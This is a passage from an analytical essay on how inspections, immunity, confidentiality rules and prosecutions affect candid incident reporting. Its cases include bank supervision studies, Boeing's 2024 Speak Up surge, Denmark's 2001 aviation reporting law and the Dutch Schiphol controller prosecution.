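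The real estimate for the 2013 inspection was 3.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual chance that a zombie firm would get more credit. Because the inspected banks were much larger than the others, the researchers repeated the test on the four smallest inspected banks and the four largest uninspected ones, and found a somewhat bigger effect.

This result could mean that the banks feared another inspection and improved their conduct generally, or that they lost their reason to prop up zombie firms once inspectors had made them recognise the losses. The 2012 inspection, which covered only some industries, supports the second explanation. Banks that feared inspectors in general should also have cut off zombie firms in the other industries, but they did so only in the inspected ones. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to inspect every sector to change behaviour in all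 of them.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a few inspections can keep a whole organisation honest. The evidence is indirect because it concerns lending rather than reporting, but lending more to a zombie firm was a way to keep a loss out of the reports. The Italian figures also count against the idea. Inspectors visited roughly one mutual bank in four each year, so every bank had reason to expect a visit eventually, yet inspectors still found misclassified loans. More banks might have misreported if they hadn't expected inspections, but the study had no such banks for comparison.

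Other research does find deterrence. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2017) examined an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance of some American banks. Those banks then did more earnings management, which means using discretion in the accounts to make profits look better or steadier. Because the banks changed their own reporting, rather than having an inspector correct it, the study is better evidence on deterrence than a count of restatements.

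Supervision may also deter only the kinds of misreporting that supervisors care about. *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?* (2017) compares banks with similar firms that have no such supervisor. The banks disclosed fewer weaknesses in their internal controls and restated their accounts less often, but they were more likely to engage in two kinds of earnings management that matter little to bank regulators. Auditors also charged banks lower fees and finished their reports sooner, which suggests that they put in less effort. Some of the banks' apparent accuracy could therefore be due to less checking for errors.

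Evidence from Italy hints that inspections can also have longer-lasting effects. After an inspection, board members were more likely to leave, and banks hired more staff to monitor and control their own work. The new staff might well catch future misclassified loans without an inspector's help, but Passalacqua and colleagues did not test whether later reports were more accurate.

### Warning of a visit

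Inspectors learn less if an organisation has time to prepare. When the European Central Bank announced a review of large banks' assets, the banks under review began to sell their riskier securities. After the review they bought risky securities again, according to *Stressed Banks?*, although they did not return to riskier lending. An examiner who looked only during the review would have thought the banks' normal holdings were safer than they were.

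A Boeing whistleblower alleged a cruder version of the same behaviour. In June 2023 the FAA told the company's factory in Renton, Washington, that it would inspect the site. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *PSI Majority Staff Memorandum* (2024) reports the whistleblower's allegation that Boeing then moved most of about 60 improperly stored parts, including 42 rudders, to hide them from the inspectors. This is one employee's unconfirmed account. If it is true, advance notice of the inspection led Boeing to conceal the problem.

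The Italian visits to mutual banks avoided this problem because they were unannounced. Surprise visits are harder to arrange at large institutions. The European Central Bank has supervised the biggest European banks since 2014, and it plans the timing of inspections with them.

### Boeing's Speak Up reports in 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off. The FAA increased its scrutiny of Boeing and had inspectors on site at its factories. In the same period, employees began sending far more concerns to Speak Up, Boeing's internal channel for safety, quality and compliance.

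Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) states that employees filed more than six times as many reports in January and February 2024 as in the same months of 2023, an increase of more than 500%. SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Using Service to Report Safety Concerns Skyrockets* (2024) cites a statement by Lisa Fahl, a Boeing vice president, that those two months brought in as many submissions as the whole of 2023. The two figures are consistent, because a year's worth of submissions in two months is six times the previous year's average rate.

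Employees were also willing to go to the regulator directly. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that tips to the FAA's own hotline also rose, and that the agency's head, Mike Whitaker, would have been a little worried if they had not. These increases suggest that employees do not always go quiet when the regulator moves in.

But the inspectors were only one of several changes in January. Boeing also promoted Speak Up more heavily after the accident. *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (FOX Business, 2024) reports that a Boeing spokesperson attributed the increase to this promotion, and Fahl gave the same explanation. The hotline figures are similarly hard to interpret, because Boeing's chief executive sent the hotline's details to every employee at Whitaker's request.

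The accident probably mattered as well. Employees who had just seen a panel come off one of their aircraft may have looked harder for defects, or taken seriously some they would once have ignored. Journalists and politicians were watching the company, which made it riskier for managers to dismiss a concern. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA also set up a committee to review submissions, similar to the committees that handle airline employees' reports. This may have reassured employees, but it could explain the early increase only if they already knew about the committee in January or February.

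The number of submissions also doesn't measure the reporting rate, and an employee who reports a hole that someone else drilled badly is not admitting a mistake. To isolate the inspectors' effect, a researcher would need to compare Boeing sites that had inspectors with sites that did not but received the same publicity, and to separate reports about the writer's own work from reports about other people's. Without such a comparison, the case shows only that internal reporting can rise sharply while a regulator is present.

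### Records that can be checked and accounts that cannot

The bank studies found strong results because inspectors can work out what a loan is worth and compare the answer with what the bank reported. They can use evidence that the bank cannot easily remove, such as missed payments, the borrower's accounts and the value of the collateral. Many entries in an incident log cannot be checked against a second source in this way. The table gives examples, starting with the record that is easiest to check.

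| Record | What an inspector can compare it with | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A bank classifies a loan as sound | Payments, collateral, emails, the borrower's own accounts | Little, if the file is complete |
| A factory records a part as properly stored | The part itself | Parts that staff moved before the visit |
| Two aircraft come too close | Radar and voice recordings | Why the controller misjudged the distance |
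| A patient receives the wrong drug and is harmed | The patient's record and the drug stock | What distracted the nurse |
| A nurse notices the wrong dose before giving it | Often nothing | The whole event |

Candid reporting matters most in the last column, because it contains the causes and the near misses. Inspectors can make it risky to leave out an event that another record shows, but they can do little to uncover a reason that only one person knows.

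In the bank studies, the bank itself misreports, to protect its capital, and an inspection can correct its figures without any loan officer having to admit to anything. This evidence is therefore about the second of the two stages at which reports go missing, when the organisation decides what to pass on. Inspectors who deter a bank from hiding losses may also make its employees more cautious about writing down their own mistakes.

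Organisations can also become less open elsewhere as their compulsory records become more accurate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures* reports that large American banks issued earnings forecasts less often after the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform that followed the financial crisis, and became less likely to publish forecasts containing bad news. This is weak evidence about inspection, because the forecasts were voluntary and addressed to investors, and the Act changed many rules at once. It does show that tighter regulation does not always make banks more forthcoming in their voluntary statements.

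None of these studies examined a bank's internal incident log. The closest is probably *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Oversight on Banks' Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), because reporting a suspicious transaction depends on somebody's judgement. But those reports concern customers' conduct, not the bank's own errors. A study of incident logs may exist, but without one, the banking evidence does not show whether a clerk who stops a payment to the wrong account just in time is more or less likely to record it when an examiner may read the entry.

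## The view that the use made of reports decides the outcome

In 2001 the Danish parliament changed what anyone could do with pilots' reports, which the aviation authority read both before and after the change. Denmark is therefore the main case for people who think that staff respond to how a report can be used, not to how many officials read it. They expect staff to accept a regulator who sees everything, provided that nobody can punish them for what they reported or release it to the press.

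On both this view and the view that access suppresses reporting, fear makes people report less candidly, but the two imply different remedies. If people are afraid of the regulator reading their reports, it should leave the collection to someone else, as the FAA did when it let NASA collect pilots' reports. But if they fear what the regulator will do with the reports, it can keep its access and give up some of its powers to act on them.

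### The terms of the Danish law

The law parliament adopted on 3 May 2001 lets the transport minister require flight crews, air traffic controllers, aviation companies, their employees and aircraft owners to report irregularities that matter for flight safety. Anyone who fails to file a required report risks a fine or up to four months in prison. The reports go to the aviation authority in full. Its staff and any experts it calls in commit a criminal offence if they disclose the contents to outsiders. They may share the information with foreign authorities under an international agreement, or where it matters for safety and the recipient has an equally strict duty of secrecy. The adopted text in Folketingstidende also obliges the authority to publish reports about the information it receives, which the original bill did not require.

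In return, courts cannot punish people under the listed parts of aviation law for irregularities they have reported as the rules require. The protection covers only the person who reports. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller can still be prosecuted unless he or she reports it too. Either can report first, as long as both meet the deadline, which SKYbrary gives as 72 hours. People therefore have a reason to report their own errors when someone else has noticed them, since staying silent could lead to prosecution.

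The immunity covers only events that caused neither an accident nor a concrete danger of one. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude in empty sky gets immunity for reporting it, but a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft must notify the accident investigators and gets no immunity for doing so. The scheme also excludes flying drunk, flying without a valid licence and carrying passengers commercially without permission.

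The government had a legal reason to combine the duty to report with immunity. The notes to the bill in Folketingstidende explain that the European Convention on Human Rights limits a state's power to force people to report their own offences and then punish them using those reports. A court might have rejected a compulsory scheme without immunity.

Denmark also gave up little by granting immunity, since the government expected that the offences in question would typically have led to fines of 1,500 to 3,000 kroner. Fear of such small fines is a weak explanation for pilots' silence in the 1990s. Some may have worried more about losing their jobs or seeing their mistakes in a newspaper. If so, the secrecy rule probably reassured them more than the immunity did.

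### The number of reports after 2001

The new system started in August 2001. Two years later, Denmark told ICAO that reports of irregularities during flights had risen by more than 75% compared with the earlier scheme. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 69% concerned flights, 24% air traffic control, 6% technical faults and 1% airports.

The 75% increase is hard to interpret because Denmark did not state the baseline. Flight reports made up 69% of the 3,617, or about 2,500. A 75% increase would imply an earlier figure of roughly 1,400 a year, but the government had counted only 356 reports from pilots at Danish airlines in 1996 and 139 in 1999. The baseline must include other reports, perhaps from private pilots or about events that used to have their own forms.

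The choice of baseline matters because reporting had collapsed after the press obtained reports in 1997. If the 75% increase applied to the airline pilots' 139 reports, they would have filed about 243, still a third fewer than in 1996. Part of the improvement may therefore be a recovery from the earlier damage. The 1996 figure also counts against the view that immunity is essential, since pilots filed those reports without protection from prosecution.

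Reporting in Denmark did at least stay at its new level, whereas a burst of reports after a publicity campaign can soon fade. The average in 2002 was 301 reports a month. By 27 March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of 308 a month, according to Christensen. This comparison slightly overstates how well reporting held up, because in 2005 a European directive added reports from ground handling staff and from people who work on navigation equipment.

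The authority also acted on the reports. When they showed many cases in which an aircraft might have entered a runway without permission, it ran a campaign in the autumn of 2002 aimed at airlines, training schools, flying clubs and others. It traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. The number of such reports from private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year, to nine in 2006. Christensen reads the fall as an improvement in safety. The campaign probably caused the initial rise by making pilots more alert to the problem. Pilots may then have become more careful or lost interest in reporting, but the total number of reports stayed steady, which makes a loss of interest less likely.

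The only official verdict on the scheme is favourable. Transport minister Flemming Hansen told parliament's transport committee in November 2006 that a review sent to parliament the year before had found the system to be working as intended. But his written answer, in Folketinget's *L 36* (2006), gives no figures from the review, and the state was judging its own scheme.

### Where the figures for Naviair come from

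A much larger figure circulates in writing on just culture. According to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, unions and regulators, reports at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair rose 65-fold, from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year.

GAIN credits the figures to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation, who also contributed to the guide. He had described the scheme in an article for a NASA workshop, published in the proceedings, *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003). The evidence that the scheme succeeded therefore comes from the person who ran it at Naviair. There is no particular reason to doubt his count, since the aviation authority's breakdown implies a similar number, about 870 air traffic control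 reports in 2002.

The weak point is the comparison between the two years' totals. GAIN also gives the number of reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. These rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The total for the earlier year was also 15, so controllers seem to have reported nothing else that year. If so, more than 900 of the 980 new reports concern other events. The events that controllers now had to report include pilots departing from their instructions and failures of radar and communication equipment, which a controller can report without admitting a mistake.

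The like-for-like increase is therefore about threefold. This is still impressive, because losses of separation are the events most likely to be a controller's fault. Danish controllers are very unlikely to have let aircraft get too close three times as often as a year earlier. Unless Naviair also widened its definition, most of the increase must come from a higher reporting rate.

The other 900 reports have some value too. Traficom's *Reporting culture*, a page of guidance from the Finnish transport regulator, says that most reports in a healthy reporting culture concern minor occurrences. The 900 reports show that controllers followed a new instruction to report more kinds of event, but they provide little evidence about whether controllers had become more candid.

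### Several changes at once

The Danish results cannot show which part of the law worked, because the parts took effect together. The table lists each part of the law and the term it affects in the earlier decision rule.

| Change | Before 2001 | From 2001 | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Pilots filed many reports voluntarily | Failure to report is an offence | Raises c, the penalty for concealment |
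| Immunity | A report could lead to prosecution | No punishment for most reported breaches | Lowers p, the chance of punishment |
| Confidentiality | The press could request reports | Disclosure by officials is a crime | Removes publicity as a punishment |
| Categories and forms | More than 20 forms | Four forms, with new types of event | Makes reporting easier and adds events to the count |

Naviair also made changes of its own. According to GAIN, it sent every controller a letter from management, ran a large briefing campaign, introduced electronic reporting and set up a new department with six investigators. Controllers received an acknowledgement when they reported and the result of the analysis later. They also had group briefings twice a year, with replays of radar recordings. These steps may have raised b, the benefit of reporting, which a statute alone would not do.

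There is limited evidence about each measure's separate effect. The duty to report was probably not enough on its own. Controllers' terms of employment had long required them to tell the accident investigators about accidents and dangerous incidents, yet in 2000 there were still worries that losses of separation were going unreported. This evidence is imperfect, because not every loss of separation is dangerous enough to fall under the old duty. The aviation authority thought that only immunity and confidentiality together would bring in enough reports, but it made this forecast while asking parliament for both.

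A researcher with access to the old forms could learn more by comparing two kinds of report. Pilots had to report collisions with birds both before and after 2001, and those reports rarely incriminate anyone, whereas reports of straying from the assigned altitude often do. If both kinds rose equally, the simpler forms and the publicity would be the likely cause. If only the incriminating reports rose, that would suggest that the protections caused the increase.

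The immunity clause in Denmark's law also restricts punishment under aviation law without mentioning discipline at work, although the government planned for airlines to receive their pilots' reports. Naviair dealt with this through its own procedures, under which a supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators reveal the writer's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence.

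In the last of these cases, Naviair may order retraining, limit the positions in which a controller works or withdraw the controller's certificate. According to SKYbrary, it never does so as a punishment. That distinction may not reassure controllers, who could hesitate to report a mistake that suggests their skills are declining. Yet an employer that ignored such a report would leave an unsafe controller at work. A scheme can therefore rule out every penalty and still leave people facing unwelcome consequences for what they report.

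### The regulator on the committee

American airlines use Aviation Safety Action Programs, which depend on agreement instead of a statute. Employees report voluntarily to a committee with representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The FAA's representative reads every report but is seldom allowed to use one against the employee who wrote it.

The design is an almost pure application of this view. Unlike NASA's scheme, it lets the regulator see reports. The FAA helps decide what to do about the hazard, and employees rely on its promise about how it will use what it learns. They need a similar promise from the airline, because it can suspend or dismiss them on its own.

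That second promise proved fragile. Between about 2006 and 2008, programmes at several airlines lapsed after management and pilots' unions clashed over discipline. They disagreed more about what the employer could do with a report than about the regulator's access to it, as people who emphasise use would expect.

The lapses do not show whether pilots became less candid, however, because reports to a programme's committee fall to zero when it ends, whatever the pilots feel. A proper test would check whether the same pilots then sent more reports to NASA, whose scheme continued, and fewer to their airline's internal log. If they did, the loss of protection from the employer would be the likely reason. The episode does reveal a practical weakness of voluntary agreements. An American airline or union could end its programme by refusing to renew it, whereas a Danish airline cannot end the national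 scheme in this way.

### The European rules

The Danish scheme became a model for the European Union's 2003 directive on aviation reporting, according to Hansen. Like the Danish scheme, the directive called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting, so other countries formally adopted much of the Danish approach, but the results were uneven.

In April 2011 the European Commission sent a questionnaire to the 27 member states, and 26 answered. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) reports that the problem they mentioned most often was just culture. Some states said they received few reports because staff feared prosecution or blame from their superiors. In some countries the courts applied the principle only partly or not at all, often because the legal authorities did not know about it.

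These replies fit the view that the use made of reports matters, since fear persisted where prosecutors and employers could still act on a report. They also make the view harder to turn into policy, because a government can copy Denmark's statute much more easily than it can change how its courts and managers behave. According to an article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2018), experts first assumed that most European states would need to amend their laws significantly, but how states applied existing laws turned out to matter as well.

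The Commission also asked each state what share of reportable events its national scheme captured. Three states said almost all, 17 said more than half, five said less than half, and one could not say. The states were rating themselves, and few can have known how many events went unreported, so the figures are best read as a sign of how confident the authorities were.

Six states wanted to hide the names of airlines and other operators from the EU's aviation safety agency. They feared that the agency would inspect operators that looked less safe, and that operators would respond by reporting less. Giving pilots immunity does not reduce an operator's incentive to report less. A guarantee that reports will never influence inspections might, but it would stop the regulator from sending inspectors where the reports suggest the most danger.

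The other finding is that confidentiality had made the shared European database much less useful. Users could not read the written accounts of events, and the states complained that this prevented serious analysis. Twelve of the 26 states had never used the data, and eight used it only occasionally. The Danish authority had insisted on full reports for the same reason. If officials need the details, the rules protecting reporters have to limit how officials use those details.

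Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, went further than the directive. It declares that the sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. Besides the limits on prosecution and disclosure set out earlier, it forbids employers to treat staff who report, or colleagues they mention, worse because of what the report contains. Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture. Each state must name a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the rules. These provisions address matters that Denmark had left to companies such as Naviair.

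There is less evidence on how well just culture rules work. In a master's thesis based on interviews and a literature review, Pont found that organisations still seemed to have a limited understanding of just culture, and that some did not comply. Woodlock's *Procedural justice for all* surveyed aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal and linked their belief that procedures were fair to how legitimate they considered the system. This association cannot show that fair treatment leads to more reports, but it is a reason to look at how employers handle actual cases, since staff in all three countries work under the same rules.

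### Immunity and bad conduct

Critics of immunity object that it lets people escape responsibility. A pilot could break a rule on purpose, file a report within 72 hours and face no penalty. GAIN partly agrees, warning that a blanket amnesty "would lack credibility in the eyes of employees" and could seem contrary to natural justice.

The usual reply, in line with Traficom's definition, is that just culture does not tolerate serious misconduct. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in the foreword to GAIN's guide that aviation organisations judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If he is right, an exception for gross negligence still leaves most people free to report.

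Denmark is a poor example of this reply, although people often use it as one. SKYbrary states that the Danish law grants no immunity for gross negligence, but according to the government's notes to the bill, immunity covers even intentional or grossly negligent breaches, as long as they caused no accident or concrete danger. The immunity clause parliament adopted has no exception for such breaches. SKYbrary's account may reflect practice at Naviair, since gross negligence is one of the grounds on which Naviair's investigators name a controller to management.

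Under the Danish law, protection depends mainly on which rule the person broke and what happened as a result, rather than on how badly they behaved. Drunk pilots get no protection, and neither does anyone whose mistake put an aircraft in real danger. The minister can also remove a type of event from the list if people abuse the scheme. One obvious unfairness is that two pilots can make the same careless mistake, and only the one who happened to meet another aircraft loses protection.

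It also has an advantage, which the decision rule makes clear. Take again a pilot whose error nobody else can discover, with b = 1 and s = 20. Suppose an official will later decide whether the error was gross negligence, one error in ten meets the test, and pilots cannot tell in advance which ones do. The expected punishment is 0.1 × 20 = 2, more than the benefit of 1, so every pilot in this position keeps quiet, including the nine in ten whose errors would not be punished. If pilots could tell, those nine would report. Reason's 10% refers to actions that contributed to bad events and not to near misses, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a vague exception can deter reports from people it was never meant to punish.

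Several member states complained to the Commission that the 2003 directive did not define gross negligence. The 2014 regulation replaced the phrase with a longer test, which requires a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. This is clearer, but somebody still has to apply it after the event. GAIN advises organisations to decide beforehand who will make that judgment, for instance a team of safety staff, operational staff and managers. An airline can follow that advice for its own disciplinary decisions, but it cannot decide for a public prosecutor, who may learn of the event from a passenger or a newspaper without any report.

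## What prosecutions of individuals did to reporting

Dutch air traffic controllers reported far fewer of their own incidents after a prosecutor charged three of them over a mix-up on a runway. This is the best-documented case of a prosecution discouraging reporting, because the controllers' employer counted the reports. The 2022 conviction of the American nurse RaDonda Vaught caused much more alarm, but most writing about its effect on reporting is prediction.

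### The incident at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and abandoned the take-off. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in the SKYbrary safety library, explains how the tower had lost track of the tow. Visibility was poor, and the radio exchange with the truck driver was unclear. The assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, so she passed on her best guess about where the tow was. The trainee controller in charge of the runway saw the tow at the runway's edge on his screen and assumed it had finished crossing. His coach was also working as the tower's supervisor, and the labels on a new panel of buttons for the runway's stop lights were ambiguous.

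Air Traffic Control the Netherlands (LVNL) published its investigation in March 1999. All 23 of its recommendations concerned matters such as equipment, staffing and procedures. The national transport safety board later reached similar conclusions. The aviation prosecutor nevertheless charged three LVNL employees, the trainee, the coach and the assistant, with providing air traffic control in a manner that was, or could be, dangerous.

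Published accounts give different dates and numbers of convictions, mainly because they refer to different stages of the case. The prosecutor brought charges around the end of 2000, about two years after the incident. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 and acquitted the assistant. The trainee and the coach appealed, and the prosecutor appealed the acquittal. A higher court took up the case in September 2002 and found all three guilty, but imposed no penalty. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), the Lund thesis mentioned earlier, dates the verdict to 8 November 2002.

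The lack of a penalty probably did little to reassure their colleagues. The court classed the case as an infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame. According to the SKYbrary entry, a controller could escape such a finding only by having been off duty. The offence was also broader than the gross negligence exceptions discussed earlier, because it covered potential danger and did not require negligence.

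According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium*, the prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, believed that a criminal response was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out of its affairs. At a symposium in 2002, she said that ideally the industry, the inspectorate and the aviation police would handle incidents so well that prosecutors had nothing left to do. LVNL replied that if anyone belonged in court, it was the organisation, because it had trained the staff, built the system and devised the procedure.

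### The fall in controllers' reports

The *Safety Evolution Guide* on open reporting from CANSO, the air traffic control industry's association, describes LVNL's practice for other members. It gives the number of reported incidents that air traffic control had caused.

| Year | Reported incidents caused by air traffic control | Compared with 2000 | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | | Charges, around the end of the year |
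| 2001 | 36 | −20% | Two fined and one acquitted in August |
| 2002 | 26 | −42% | All three found guilty on appeal |
| 2003 | 27 | −40% | |
| 2004 | 45 | 0% | |

Several accounts say that reports halved, which slightly overstates the fall in this series. The SKYbrary entry gives a 50% fall in all incident reports from controllers, while the Public Prosecution Service gives the same figure for serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself. The journalist Julian Moxon also gives 50%, and quotes LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, as saying "We are still suffering because of it". These figures are probably not independent, because LVNL held the data and its safety manager, Job Brüggen, told the story at the prosecutors' own symposium. LVNL also had a reason to publicise the fall, because it was campaigning for legal protection for its staff.

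Counts this small fluctuate by chance. If incidents are independent and their underlying rate stays the same, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum. For 2000 and 2002, this is √(45 + 26), or about 8.4. The actual difference is more than twice that, and chance alone would produce a gap of 19 or more about one time in 40. The count was equally low in 2003, which makes chance an even less likely explanation. But the series starts in 2000, two years after the incident, so we cannot tell from it whether 45 was a normal year.

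A real fall in incidents, whether from lighter traffic or a safer tower, does not fit the numbers well. The figures do not adjust for traffic, but traffic would have had to fall by two-fifths to account for the drop by itself. LVNL had just received a long list of recommendations for making the tower safer, but if safety improvements explained the low count in 2003, they must have worn off by 2004, when the count returned to 45. Safety improvements would not normally wear off that quickly. Flight International reports that Erik Merckx, a safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said the Dutch fall had not been reflected across Europe. His evidence was limited because Eurocontrol's reporting programme was still new, but it counts against a cause that affected the whole continent.

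Controllers' own statements also suggest that they were afraid. The Public Prosecution Service quotes their attitude as "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket." When an investigator entered the traffic room, they would shout a warning that the Gestapo was in the house. According to CANSO, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. If so, the reports they did file were less useful, and the yearly totals understate the damage. Nobody seems to have measured this by comparing the wording of reports from before and after the trial.

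Reports were already falling in 2001, although the decline is usually said to have followed the convictions of 2002. Houtman shows a dip in 2001 for both severe and less severe incidents. The charges and the first trial may therefore have been enough to discourage controllers from reporting, well before the final verdict.

The number of reports was back at 45 in 2004, before the new legal protection for people who report took effect in 2006 or at the start of 2007 (LVNL's accounts differ). The new law therefore cannot explain the recovery, although people often present the Dutch story as if it did. Controllers may have become less afraid over time, or the public campaign for protection may have convinced them that another prosecution was unlikely. More incidents may also have occurred in 2004, with people still reporting a smaller share of them.

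### Two airlines that saw no fall

Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines that had had accidents whether their pilots had reported less after a criminal investigation. In one case the prosecutor took pilots to court, and the other ended after an inquiry by an investigating judge. Neither airline saw a fall in reports after the accident, the start of the prosecution or the sentencing.

The evidence from the airlines is weak because it consists of what they told a researcher. One airline supplied a chart that showed a fall in reporting in 2003 and a later rise. Houtman could not link the fall to the start of the investigation, and the airline credited the rise to a campaign for more reporting. The airline conceded that there might have been an effect too small to see in its figures. Still, these pilots worked in the same country as the controllers and under the same criminal law, so a prosecution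 does not always lead to a visible drop in reporting.

Houtman suggests that alarm may spread faster in a control tower because controllers talk to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot spends it with one other person. It may also matter that the accused controllers worked for the same organisation as everyone whose reports LVNL was counting, and that many of their colleagues did the same job. Houtman did not test either explanation.

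The thesis draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires with people in aviation, the justice system and related fields. It concludes that prosecution discourages reporting, but the pilots and controllers who explained why they did not report seldom named fear of prosecution first. They also mentioned shame and the inconvenience of reporting, and they tended to report what recording equipment would reveal anyway. Houtman knew both sides of the dispute but was not a detached observer, having spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL.

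### The agreement with prosecutors

LVNL, the airline KLM and the professional associations spent years trying to persuade officials to change the rules. According to CANSO, everyone agreed that the situation was bad for reporting, but officials answered that the law was the law, and some advised people who did not want to risk prosecution to find another occupation. The talks began to progress when LVNL went to the press and members of parliament started to question ministers.

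The resulting arrangement combines legislation with instructions to prosecutors. LVNL (2024) lists its terms in a description of good practice for other air traffic services. The state takes no legal action over a violation it learned about through a mandatory report, unless there was intent or gross negligence. A prosecutor who wants data from a company's internal safety investigation after such a report needs permission from an investigating judge. A letter instructs all prosecution offices to prosecute, in principle, only accidents, serious incidents, serious danger and systematic violations, and only where intent or gross negligence was the cause.

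Even when a prosecution goes ahead, Dutch prosecutors cannot use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it to guide their inquiries and as evidence against other people. A controller who describes a colleague's mistake could therefore help to convict the colleague. Prosecutors also cannot promise that a case will never reach court, because a judge can order them to proceed if someone complains about their decision not to prosecute. The Dutch protection, like the Danish law, is therefore less than full immunity.

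Reports go to an analysis bureau inside the transport inspectorate, which forwards only those that raise a suspicion of intent or gross negligence. More unusually, prosecutors, the bureau and industry representatives meet four times a year to discuss actual cases, including borderline ones. Airlines can learn from these meetings what the prosecutor is likely to treat as gross negligence, which should reduce the uncertainty that discourages reporting when an exception is vague.

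LVNL also tells prosecutors about serious incidents and later sends them the conclusions of its investigation, so the people with the most power to punish controllers may hear about these incidents sooner than they otherwise would. LVNL reports that prosecutors have started no case in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years, and it describes its reporting culture as excellent. CANSO says a panel from other air traffic services recognised LVNL's methods as among the best in the industry. LVNL's experience fits the view that staff care about what officials do with information, not only who receives it. However, the panel's praise does not measure how candidly staff report. LVNL says it analyses about 2,000 incident reports a year, but that figure covers all kinds of reports and cannot be compared with the 45 in the table above.

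Prosecutors have also made silence riskier, at least for private pilots. The Public Prosecution Service states that open reporting counts in a person's favour and that failure to take responsibility may be a reason to prosecute. In 2019 a flying instructor near Hilversum had to swerve to avoid another aircraft. The other pilot refused to discuss the event with the airport manager, and months later claimed that he had struck a bird. The court did not believe him and fined him €2,000, half of it conditional. In another case, a pilot had not reported a near-collision that prosecutors thought might amount to gross negligence. They dropped the case after he proved willing to discuss it with the other pilot, on condition that he explain the lessons to his flying club.

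In terms of the earlier decision rule, these practices lower the expected punishment for reporting and raise the penalty for concealment. They barely change the chance of discovery, since prosecutors heard of the Hilversum pilot only because the instructor had seen him.

Some distrust of prosecutors remains. At a safety meeting in Breda in March 2023, an audience member objected that "Being a suspect is not compatible with Just Culture!" The Dutch prosecutors van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh write in *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture* that this was not the first sign of confusion about their role. A person under investigation has to live with being a suspect even if the prosecutor eventually finds no gross negligence, and an agreement about the final decision does not remove that burden.

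### The public register of serious incidents

In 2014 LVNL went further and began publishing its serious incidents on its website. A separate CANSO *Safety Evolution Guide* describes the procedure. LVNL publishes events for which air traffic control was responsible and which it has reported to the Dutch Safety Board, such as two aircraft coming too close to each other or a landing on an occupied runway. It posts a short notice within five working days and, when the investigation is complete, adds a factual description, its conclusions and any measures it has taken. It does not publish reports on accidents that involve damage, injury or death.

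Danish pilots had feared this kind of public disclosure in the 1990s, yet LVNL reports no loss of trust. LVNL's *Safety Communication* states that after almost ten years the practice is well accepted among controllers and their feedback is positive. LVNL has also found that the press takes little interest in incidents that LVNL itself reveals. Prosecutors use the register to check that LVNL follows up on incidents. According to LVNL, this makes them more willing to stay out of cases in which nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

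This disclosure might do less harm than the Danish one because LVNL chooses what to publish and describes the event in its own words, whereas journalists in Denmark obtained pilots' original reports. Dutch controllers also know the criteria in advance. By 2014 they had had legal protection for at least seven years, so publication could embarrass them but carried little risk of prosecution. The same register might have had a very different effect in 2002.

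The register also covers only the most serious events, many of which would be discovered even if the controller said nothing. Fear of publication is more likely to affect how frankly a controller explains a mistake, or whether anyone reports a minor lapse that could turn out to be serious. LVNL's statement that controllers accept the practice does not show whether publication has had either effect. A better test would compare the number of minor reports, and the detail in them, before and after 2014.

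### How much one case can support

In 2024, more than 20 years after the trial, LVNL called the Dutch experience "one of the only reported cases in ANSPs" (air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control) of a prosecution harming safety reporting. There are at least three possible reasons why so few cases have been reported. Prosecutions of controllers are rare, so there may have been few opportunities to observe an effect. Other organisations may not have kept or published the relevant counts. Or prosecutions elsewhere may not have reduced reporting much. The second and third explanations have opposite implications, and only counts from other countries could show which is right.

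Swiss courts convicted several air traffic controllers in 2018 and 2019. Lynch (2019), in *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling*, reported that the federal court had upheld a controller's conviction, the first in Switzerland to take legal effect. Controllers' representatives warned that the ruling would harm safety.

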